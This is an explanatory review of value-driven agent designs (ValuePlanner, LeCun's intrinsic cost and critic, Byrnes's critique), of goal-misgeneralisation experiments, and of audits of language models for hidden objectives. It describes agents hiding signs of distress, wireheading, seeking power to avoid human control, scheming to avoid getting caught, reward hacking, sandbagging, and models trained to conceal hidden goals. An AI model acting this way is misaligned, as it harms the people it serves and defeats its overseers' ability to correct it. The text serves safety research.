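Zhang and colleagues also ran ValuePlanner without the review after each subgoal. Value gain rose from 17.08 to 18.30, and the share of executions that failed rose from 2.97 to 5.13 per cent. Both differences are small compared with the variation in the scores. Zhang and colleagues say the reviews make plans more coherent and avoid unnecessary walking, and that value gain doesn't fully reflect this. They may be right, but they report no separate measure of coherence. If value gain leaves out something this important about a good plan, a lead of five points on it is also harder to interpret.

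### What people made of the behaviour

Two small studies compared the model's judgements with those of people. In one, 13 participants compared pairs of behaviour records from different agents in the same situation and said which better served each value and which was better overall. Zhang and colleagues report that the participants' choices correlated strongly with GPT-5-thinking's scores. This is good evidence that the scores aren't arbitrary, though people may also be impressed by an agent that simply gets more done.

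In the other study, participants read 16 records of ValuePlanner's behaviour and guessed the order of its values. Their guesses were clearly more accurate than random ones. This is better evidence than the automatic alignment score because the participants couldn't see the weights. The study doesn't show that ValuePlanner's values are easier to infer than the other agents', since participants judged only ValuePlanner's records.

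### Changing the weights

Zhang and colleagues got their most relevant results for controllability by changing the weights while keeping the starting situation the same. With equal energy and hunger, a "hedonist" mostly chose leisure and a "steward" mostly cleaned. When they shifted weight from hedonism to stewardship in steps of 0.1, the agent gained more stewardship and less hedonism, as anyone reading the weights would expect.

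Gains in stewardship and environmental security did not separate in this way but rose together, because tidying a room serves both. An engineer who found the agent too fussy about tidiness and cut the weight on stewardship might see little change, because the weight on environmental security would still favour tidying. The weight on enrichment could also favour it, since the definition of enrichment mentions cleaning up after a meal.

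The overlap also makes the total depend on how a language model sorts an action into categories. Suppose all three weights are 0.8 and the agent wipes the table after dinner. If the model assigns a gain of 3 to stewardship alone, the total is 2.4. If it assigns a gain of 3 to each of the three values, the total is 7.2. The persona is the same in both cases, and both answers fit the written definitions.

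Zhang and colleagues ask in the prompt for objective and consistent scores, so that the same behaviour always gets the same marks, but a prompt can't guarantee this. The scorer, GPT-5-thinking, is at least a different model from the planner. Both receive the same definitions, though, so if they misinterpret "stewardship" in the same way, a bad plan would seem good to both.

When ValuePlanner plans, it puts the weights into a prompt as text, along with an instruction to maximise the weighted total, and GPT-4.1 answers with subgoals or criticism. A program applies the value-gain equation, which multiplies the weights by the gains, only afterwards, to score the result. In CLARION, the drive strengths enter the sum that selects the goal, so an engineer can recompute the choice. ValuePlanner's weights are just as readable, but they explain a choice only to the extent that the language model has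 followed its instructions.

The robot's drives are easier to check because they are fixed Python expressions. A language model may misread "sort the apples" when it writes the expression, but an engineer can test the result with a few made-up positions before the robot starts. ValuePlanner's model interprets "stewardship" again for every plan, so an engineer who has checked its interpretation in the kitchen can't assume it will be the same in the nursery.

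Even the names of the values can affect behaviour. ValuePlanner's model receives the word "stewardship" along with its definition, whereas the small network behind CLARION's "honor" drive receives only numbers. An engineer could test the name's effect by changing it to "obedience", keeping the definition and weight, and counting how many subgoals change. If many changed, the agent's behaviour would depend partly on the model's associations with the word, which aren't written down in the design.

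## LeCun and Byrnes: fixed drives with a learned critic

In ValuePlanner, a language model reinterprets "stewardship" for every plan. Designers could avoid this by writing the drives into the agent as fixed functions and training a network only to predict their outputs. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed an agent of this kind in 2022. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain has a similar design. LeCun expects the fixed drives to keep the agent steerable, but Byrnes argues that the agent may come to pursue things nobody wrote down, because it acts on what it has learned to expect from its drives.

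### A cost made of two weighted sums

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep its average "discomfort" low. Its *world model* is a network that predicts how a situation will change if the agent takes a given action. A cost module then gives each situation s a number:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

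The *intrinsic cost* (IC) contains the fixed drives. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for a low battery, excessive force and dangerous heat. Social terms could also make human company and praise pleasant and human pain unpleasant. The *trainable cost* (TC) is the critic. It predicts future intrinsic cost and can also represent learned subgoals.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost functions, because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. However, a module in the agent called the *configurator* changes the weights u and v to suit the current task, whereas in ValuePlanner a person chose the weights and they stayed fixed. If the configurator set the weight on human pain to zero during a difficult job, the drive would remain unaltered in the code but have no effect. An engineer therefore needs a log of the weights as well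 as the definitions of the drives.

To train the critic, the agent stores each situation with the time and the intrinsic cost. The critic later receives an old situation and tries to predict the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ afterwards. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error:

(IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ))²

The best prediction under this rule is the average. If the battery cost measured an hour after leaving the dock was 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half, the critic should learn to predict 0.4.

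### One planning step

Suppose the household robot is again at 20 per cent charge with a parcel to fetch. LeCun's planning cycle has seven steps:

1. Perception: a network encodes the scene, and the cost module scores it.
2. Proposal: the *actor*, the module that chooses actions, suggests a sequence, such as driving to the dock and charging.
3. Simulation: the world model predicts the situations that would follow.
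4. Evaluation: the cost module scores each predicted situation, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. Planning: the actor changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating the simulation as often as necessary.
6. Action: the robot carries out the first action or first few actions, then starts again from what it now observes.
7. Memory: the robot stores the situations and their costs for training the critic.

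The table shows an example evaluation with invented numbers. The battery cost is the shortfall from 80 per cent, with a weight of 1. The parcel cost is a learned subgoal in the critic, because designers would not hard-wire a drive for parcels.

| | Dock first | Parcel first |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cost over three predicted situations | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.65 + 0.7 = 1.95 |
| Parcel cost over the same situations | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7 |
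| Total with a parcel weight of 1 | 2.4 | 2.65 |
| Total with a parcel weight of 1.5 | 3.15 | 3.0 |

The robot docks first when the parcel weight is 1 and fetches the parcel first when it is 1.5. An engineer with these numbers could recompute the choice, as in CLARION, and see whether a drive, a subgoal or a weight decided it. The predicted situations are harder to check because they come from a learned model.

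Planning takes a lot of computation, so LeCun also has the agent train a policy to imitate its plans. Afterwards the agent can act on habit, without using the world model or the cost. If an engineer changes the cost assigned to a low battery, the planner's choices change immediately, but habits the agent learned under the old cost may not.

### LeCun's case for built-in objectives

LeCun argues that designing an objective is much easier than programming a complete behaviour, and that the result is more robust. For example, a robot whose objective is to get a parcel into the kitchen can look for another route when a pushchair blocks the hall.

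LeCun has since made a stronger claim about safety. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design rather than through fine-tuning. That August, he described "objective-driven AI" in a LinkedIn post, as Telecomlive's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with 'Godfather of AI'* (2025) reports. Crest Africa quotes him as writing that designers should build AI systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people set for them, and only within guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as essential guardrails and added simpler ones, such as "don't run people over".

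LeCun still held this view in 2026. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about AI in science, he predicts that people will remain the "boss" of AI systems that are better than they are at individual problems. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with rogue agents, including OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

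Later that month in Seoul, LeCun said that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act, instead of relying only on rules learned in training. He admitted that building such systems would not be simple, but he considers it an engineering problem. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported the speech in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

A guardrail, meaning a constraint that the agent checks before acting, would provide the veto that Mikeda and Goertzel's scoring formula lacks. Under the 2022 cost, saving enough battery could outweigh the risk of passing close to a toddler, but a guardrail would reject the plan however low the battery was. The guardrail would also have to cover habitual actions, which skip the planner.

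The drive "don't run people over" suits this approach well because a robot can measure where people are and predict where its own wheels will go. Empathy is much harder to measure, and Byrnes's criticism is mostly about drives like empathy.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and its learning algorithms start from random settings and improve during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains what Byrnes calls "business logic" specified by the genes. It also contains the innate drives, such as the ones that make pain bad and make food good when a person is hungry.

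Byrnes's steering subsystem corresponds roughly to LeCun's intrinsic cost. However, LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem.

Byrnes's model also has learned *assessors*, which use a person's current thought or plan to predict which signals the steering subsystem will produce. One assessor might predict that food is coming, so that the mouth waters at the thought of lunch. Another predicts how good or bad things will turn out overall, as LeCun's critic does. The steering subsystem also uses these predictions, so an idea can attract or repel someone before anything has happened.

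In this model, every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the innate drives. The genes can't contain a definition of justice, so the desire for it has to be learned.

### How a robot learns to avoid the nursery

The same process can happen in LeCun's agent. Suppose the household robot has a fixed drive that its designers call "human distress". It outputs a cost of 1 when a detector registers crying or a pained face, and 0 otherwise. A real critic would be a large network, but the simplified one here adds up a learned number for each concept active in the world model. All the numbers start at 0.

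1. By observing the house, the world model has learned to represent "vacuuming", "night" and "nursery". The drive's definition contains none of them.
2. One night the robot vacuums the nursery. A child wakes up and cries, and the drive outputs 1.
3. The critic had predicted 0, so its error is 1. Training adds a quarter of the error to the number for each active concept, so each rises to 0.25.
4. The next night the planner considers the same job. The critic predicts a cost of 0.75 before anyone has cried, and the planner looks for something else.
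5. The robot vacuums the kitchen and nobody cries. The critic had predicted 0.5 for "vacuuming" and "night" together, so each of these falls by a quarter of 0.5, to 0.125. "Nursery" stays at 0.25.

The robot now tends to avoid the nursery, even during the day when the child would like it to bring a toy. Suppose it later vacuums there at night while playing a lullaby, and the child stays asleep. The critic had predicted 0.5 again, so all four numbers fall by 0.125, and "lullaby" ends up at −0.125. Adding a lullaby now makes any plan look slightly better, although the person who wrote the drive never mentioned nurseries or lullabies.

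Some of this happens because the critic has had too little training, and more nights would correct it. But training can only bring the critic's predictions closer to whatever the detector measures.

### Hiding the signs of distress

The same robot could work in either of two houses. In one, the detector also receives sound from a microphone in the nursery. In the other, it has only the robot's own microphone, which picks up very little through a closed door. The robot is now vacuuming in the hall, and the noise makes the child cry whether the nursery door is open or shut.

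Suppose the detector reacts to 95 per cent of the crying it can hear, gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time, and picks up crying through the closed door 10 per cent of the time. After enough experience, the critic's predictions approach these averages:

| Plan | Child | With a nursery microphone | With only the robot's microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop vacuuming | Asleep | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Continue with the door open | Crying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
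| Shut the door and continue | Crying | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Leaving the floor dirty adds another 0.30 to the cost of stopping, for a total of 0.35 in both houses. Stopping is still the best plan in the house with the nursery microphone. In the other house, shutting the door has a cost of only 0.10, so the robot does that and carries on.

Both robots have the same drive with the same weight, and both critics predict it correctly, but one robot has learned to let the child sleep and the other to muffle the crying. An engineer who read only the definition of "human distress" would expect both robots to behave the same way.

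A guardrail wouldn't necessarily help. A rule that rejects any plan with predicted distress above 0.5 would stop the robot in the first house from vacuuming while the child cried, but the plan to shut the door in the second house would pass easily.

The problem can also arise when the signs have been reliable throughout training. Suppose a third robot learns in a house where the nursery has no door. Its critic could assign the cost to either "child upset" or "crying within earshot". The two always occur together in that house, so both possible critics fit the data equally well. If the robot moves to a house where the nursery has a door, the first critic predicts a high cost for shutting it while the child is crying, and the second predicts a low one. The fixed drive therefore underdetermines what the agent learns to pursue. Researchers have seen agents trained on reward learn the wrong one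 of two such goals, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

A robot that starts with the better critic may still lose it. If the robot ever shuts the door on a crying child, its memory will record a low intrinsic cost, and training will move the critic towards "crying within earshot".

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls the two dangers "under-sculpting", where the reward has not corrected the agent's desires enough, and "over-sculpting", where the correction continues until the desires also fit the reward's flaws. Freezing the critic would protect the concept "child upset" if the robot had learned it, but would also preserve the aversion to the nursery.

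### Byrnes's objections to LeCun's plan

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture could lead to controllable, kind AI. But this would require an intrinsic cost that nobody knows how to write, and LeCun's paper has only a few sentences about the social drives.

Byrnes first considers the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity, which are easy to write. An agent with a hunger drive might reason that people could refuse to recharge it, which would give it a reason to sweet-talk them or to make sure it no longer needs their permission. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons to gain power and avoid human control.

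Byrnes thinks that leaving out these drives may not solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell have the same side effect. Treating the agent well may not be enough either. Byrnes argues that good treatment makes people kind only because they have other drives that favour kindness. Sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, but may cooperate only while it benefits them.

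How serious this is depends on the agent's abilities. A robot whose world model predicts only one minute ahead can't plan for what its owners might refuse next year. Byrnes is writing about systems that can do human-level research, and LeCun also wants to build agents that can plan over long periods.

The drives for kindness are harder to build. LeCun doesn't specify them in detail, so Byrnes sketches one way to do it. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain weighted negatively. The designers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

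This network might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the robot for the drug. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe the agent wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim it would necessarily seek out this scenario.

The frozen network has to score situations unlike any the raters saw, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner makes both tasks harder because it searches for whatever gets the best score. Byrnes imagines an agent that likes films of happy people and starts editing its own films. It finds that certain strange textures score even higher and ends up watching them on a loop, with a reason to stop anyone who might switch the film off.

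Byrnes also objects to leaving the problem until later, because researchers who finish the rest of the architecture first could end up knowing how to build capable agents but not how to make them care about people.

### What the drive measures when the model changes

One reader replied that the intrinsic cost wouldn't take raw video as its input. LeCun's paper supports this, since the cost module receives the encoded situation from the perception module or the world model. This could help the robot in the second house, whose world model may well predict that the child is still crying behind the door. An intrinsic cost connected to that prediction would stay high even though the robot heard nothing.

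Somebody would first have to find "child crying" among the world model's learned variables. Byrnes argues that labelling also becomes harder, because these variables include how the agent is thinking about a scene. If a person feels physically well but is deeply unhappy, the right label depends on which of the two the agent is considering.

The world model also keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. Suppose variable 17 means "person crying" when the designers connect the drive to it. After more training, the same variable might respond to anyone with an open mouth, including someone laughing. The drive's code would be identical and its author could still explain it, but the drive would no longer be tied specifically to crying. Byrnes asks how an immutable cost can work with changing variables, and the part of LeCun's proposal that describes the cost module doesn't explain this.

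A commenter suggests training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text. The commenter would also slow learning in the world model's higher levels, perhaps so much that little changes in five years, so that everything connected to the model could adapt in time. These ideas grew into a separate essay, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which proposes changes to LeCun's architecture. Slow learning would make the drives easier to trust, but the agent would lose much of the benefit of learning.

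LeCun's cost module creates a further risk because it is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change anywhere in its networks would affect the cost. LeCun wants to use this information for learning as well as planning, and mentions perception among the modules it can reach. If designers trained perception to lower the cost, the robot could lower its "human distress" cost by getting worse at recognising distress. To prevent this form of wireheading, the designers would have to train perception only on accuracy.

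### Safety by design or by repair

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023) collects some of LeCun's replies to safety critics in general. He expects engineers to make AI safe by refining it step by step, and considers it premature to call the problem unsolvable. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares AI to aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

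The comparison works for the robot that shuts the nursery door. Its owners would find out, the manufacturer would install a microphone, and the next model would behave better. Explicit drives would help, because the engineers could see that the drive and its weight were fine, then look for the fault in the detector.

It works less well for an agent that has learned to hide its effects from the people making the repairs. Byrnes also expects fixes to be difficult even when engineers can reproduce a failure, because nobody knows how to make a network robust against a planner that searches for the network's mistakes. If that is right, the planner would just find another flaw after each repair. LeCun's confidence is justified only if there is reason to think the flaws will run out, or will stay small as agents become more capable.

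Byrnes's argument shows that a fixed drive that responds to human distress is compatible with very bad learned goals, but it gives no way to calculate how likely those goals are. Byrnes also accepts human kindness as evidence that some design would probably work, though perhaps only for an agent that grows up in a human body among people.

Byrnes sees one advantage in the architecture. Even if the world model and the critic each consist of a trillion unreadable numbers, engineers know where each is stored and how it learns. If they learned to read the critic well enough, they could compare the agent's motivations with the intended ones, without first needing a perfect intrinsic cost. For example, before the robot met a crying child, they could have found that the critic in the second house gives "door shut" a low cost.

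A commenter warns against relying too much on the labels, because the actor may learn to do something other than minimise the critic's prediction, and information about values may leak into the world model. Engineers would therefore have to check that changing the critic's output changes the plan.

### Looking for a better reward function

In 2025, Byrnes turned from LeCun's plan to reward functions in general. *Reward Function Design* calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes puts almost every reward function in the research literature in this group, and argues that all such functions will eventually lead capable AI to scheme, meaning it will act cooperatively while secretly looking for opportunities to do serious harm.

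Suppose the owners penalise the household robot whenever they catch it shutting the door on the crying child. "Don't shut the door" and "don't get caught" then earn the same reward when the owners are watching, and the second earns more when they aren't. A reward based partly on the robot's thoughts could penalise the plan itself. But this requires a reliable method for reading the plan, and the robot might learn to think about it in a form that method would miss.

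Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, calls for research on which reward function, if any, would make an AI care about people for their own sake. Byrnes wants researchers to learn from biology, where social drives already work, and complains that the people trying hardest to build reinforcement-learning agents are neglecting the question. Byrnes followed this in 2026 with essays including *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

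One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that any single-number reward can be safe under heavy optimisation, however well designed. The reader sees the reward as only one part of the solution, alongside the training environment, constraints, interpretability and multiple objectives. The objection also applies to LeCun's cost module, which has many terms but adds them into one number before the planner uses them. Guardrails outside that sum would partly answer the objection.

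Another option is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers what people want from what they do. LeCun lists this among four ways to specify an agent's behaviour and expects it to produce a new term in the critic. In the discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes doubts it would solve the problem, because the designers would still have to find which of the world model's variables stand for a person or that person's values. Byrnes also suspects the method would not work with brain-like AI, and isn't convinced that a superintelligent system would be much safer if it wanted whatever a particular person wants right now.

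### What LeCun and others have built

LeCun calls the 2022 paper a position paper and doesn't claim to be the first to propose its ideas. Engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, and LeCun compares the training of the critic to A2C, an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper combines these methods with an intrinsic cost that includes social drives, but it doesn't test whether the combination makes an agent kind or steerable.

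LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which develops world models for uses such as robotics, healthcare and industrial control. The company promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but its description of the technology doesn't mention an intrinsic cost or a trained critic. Singapore EDB's *AI 'godfather' raises S$1.3 billion for startup* quotes LeCun as saying that the company's prototypes have "some level of common sense". That is a claim about prediction, and an agent could correctly predict that a child will go on crying behind a closed door without giving the crying any weight in its decisions.

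Byrnes's argument is also theoretical, but researchers could test its central claim with a simple experiment in a simulated house. They would train several agents with the same distress drive, change only whether a closed door hides the crying, and count how often each agent shuts the door. Agents trained without a door would be the most informative. If they usually left the door open when they first encountered one, and still did after further training, that would support LeCun's side.

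## Agents trained on reward alone and what can be read from them

Researchers have already tested agents trained on reward alone in experiments much like the one with the nursery door. They train an agent in a world where two different goals earn the same reward, then change the world so that the goals conflict.

Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it carries to the kitchen, and in training the parcel is always by the front door. If the postman later leaves a parcel at the back door, the robot may bring a boot from the front door instead, because "bring whatever is by the front door" earned the same reward in training as "find the parcel". The reward function correctly describes what the designers wanted, but an observer can't tell from it which goal the robot learned.

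### A coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike a reward-hacking agent, it earns little of the designers' reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents trained with PPO on modified arcade games.

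| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is somewhere random | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is somewhere random | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | The maze has a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
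| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

In the last game, only opening a chest earns a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. In the test, some agents spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in their inventory at the corner of the screen.

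Varying the goal's position during training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Teaching agents to find the cheese was harder, because they kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region of the maze.

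### When the critic and the behaviour disagree

Byrnes hoped that engineers could learn an agent's motivations by reading its critic. Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in CoinRun by giving the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin, and comparing its predictions. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An engineer would conclude that the agent had learned to reach the wall where the coin used to be.

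They then made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall and an agent that followed it would have stopped there. The policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

This matters less for an agent that uses its critic before every action, as LeCun's planner does. But LeCun's agent also turns its plans into habits that run without the critic, and an engineer who had read only the critic could be just as wrong about those habits.

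### How rare can the exceptions be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few unusual training levels may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. If each level is worth at most 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of them, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

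In two of the three maze games, standard training produced the wrong goal until the two goals called for different behaviour in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. An agent that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels keeps placing the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralise badly on any mix of the available levels.

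Their best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. However, it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for every level. A version that estimated this score from experience did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels and that designers can create those levels. The robot's designers, for example, would have to simulate a house where parcels sometimes arrive at the back door.

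### Predicting goals from the training history

An observer could also try to infer an agent's goals from everything it was trained on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned a single target, such as a red cross, and others learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, some in colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

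The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score. For 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze had followed colour. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

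To explain this, Brown and Young model an agent's goals with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target is valuable enough, and features that are easier to learn gain more. The following example uses their equations with invented numbers. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, training stops when the target's value reaches 5, and shape gains four times as much as colour.

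| Value | After training on blue crosses | After further training on red crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4.8 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 |
| Red | 0 | 0.2 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 4 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 more, and most of that goes to "cross". If the agent must then choose between a blue ring and a red ring, the model predicts it will choose blue 69 per cent of the time, although its most recent rewards were all for red objects. Someone who read only the latest reward function would have predicted red.

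Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 settings, shared by all 298 agents in an expanded set. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests, since a version that ignored it did almost as well. All the agents used the same type of network in the same kind of maze. The researchers also already knew to look for colour and shape, and nobody has a similar list of features for a household.

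### When training writes the reward

In the agents discussed so far, people wrote the reward and training produced the policy, but training can also produce the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the designers' measure of success, which they compare to evolutionary fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads to the most success over the agent's lifetime.

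Suppose the robot's owners care only about how many parcels it delivers in its first month. The designers could train one robot with a reward for deliveries and another with the same reward plus one for touching doors. If the second robot delivers more parcels because it finds the doors sooner, its reward is better by the owners' standard. But someone who read that reward would wrongly conclude that the owners cared about doors.

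Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through candidate rewards, which limited them to simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), their approach still showed that intuition alone is not always adequate for devising a good reward. This lesson also applies to people who write needs by hand.

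Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the search with training. Their intrinsic reward is the output of a recurrent network, which can use the agent's whole history. Each round has four steps:

1. The program creates an agent with a random policy and gives it a task.
2. The agent updates its policy several times using only the intrinsic reward.
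3. The program calculates how a small change in the reward network would have changed those updates, and so the task reward over the agent's lifetime.
4. It adjusts the reward network in the direction that would have helped.

After many simulated lifetimes, the network can train new agents from scratch.

### What the learned reward revealed

Zheng and colleagues examined the network by plotting its output for different sequences of behaviour. In one world, object B was always bad, while the values of A and C changed from one lifetime to the next. In an example where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the network encouraged the agent to try A, then C, then return to A, and discouraged B throughout. In another world, the agent had to find an invisible goal. The network rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, then stopped encouraging exploration.

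In a world where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, a plot shows the network starting to penalise the agent's current habit a few episodes before the swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster.

These plots show what the network rewards in the cases the researchers chose, but they don't give a formula for the reward. "Curiosity" is the researchers' name for a pattern in the plots, not for a separate part of the network. The researchers knew what to plot because they had designed the worlds. To find out whether the network anticipated the swap by counting episodes, they could have moved the swap to episode 300 and checked whether the penalty still came just before episode 250.

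They tested whether the reward captured what to do or just a particular way of doing it. The same network helped train agents whose controls were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that learned with a different algorithm. Policies copied from other agents did poorly with reversed controls, though the best copied policy did better when the controls stayed the same. A learned reward can therefore transfer a goal between agents, even if nobody can write that goal down.

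### Artificial Id: no reward at all

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) removes the reward signal as well. A tiny controller program with at most 20 adjustable numbers moves a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. Controllers that stay near food last longer and leave more copies, but no controller receives a goal, a score or its remaining lifetime.

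As Shkolnikov acknowledges, the system still has selection pressure. A person also wrote the rule about food, and someone who read it would probably expect the controllers to learn to steer towards food.

In the first world, the agents learned to push backwards. A guidance signal built in by Shkolnikov was already pulling the body towards the food. The backward push kept the body too slow to change its heading, and the two forces together held it just inside the feeding zone. Shkolnikov confirmed this by replacing the controller with a constant push that used no sensors, which worked equally well. A handwritten controller that steered by its sensors did better, so selection had produced an easier but less effective solution.

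Shkolnikov then made the guidance signal out of date, so that a constant push could keep the body in the feeding zone for at most 40.5 per cent of the time. In three runs, the evolved controllers spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of their time there. Removing the food sensor's input sharply reduced their performance, which showed that they now depended on it.

In the third world, Shkolnikov reversed left and right on that sensor halfway through. Controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Populations that kept evolving recovered to above 40.5 per cent in all three runs. Their typical weight on the food sensor changed sign, so an engineer could see the new behaviour in a single number. Few learned agents are this easy to read, and this one is readable because it is so small.

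Shkolnikov proposes, but did not test, joining a larger drive of this kind to a language model. The drive would influence what the system keeps pursuing, and the language model would work out how to pursue it. The experiment suggests a danger in this combination, because a drive that keeps adapting could stop following a safety rule if breaking the rule helped the drive persist.

### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

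Language models first learn to predict human text, so unlike a maze agent, they are not trained on reward alone. But their later training often includes rewards, and investigators have to look for what a model has learned to pursue because it is not written down as a drive.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective, trained it further to conceal that objective, and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators without access to model internals failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

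Four teams and one model are too few to show which tools work best, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

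| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best methods work from outside the model, using a second AI model to write varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped with some models. One such tool showed that a model was representing ideas about AI regulation, which raised the number of runs that detected its bias against regulation from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16. However, two of the outside methods detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

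The investigator didn't always draw the right conclusion from the evidence. One model tended to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The internal tool revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behavior. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have.

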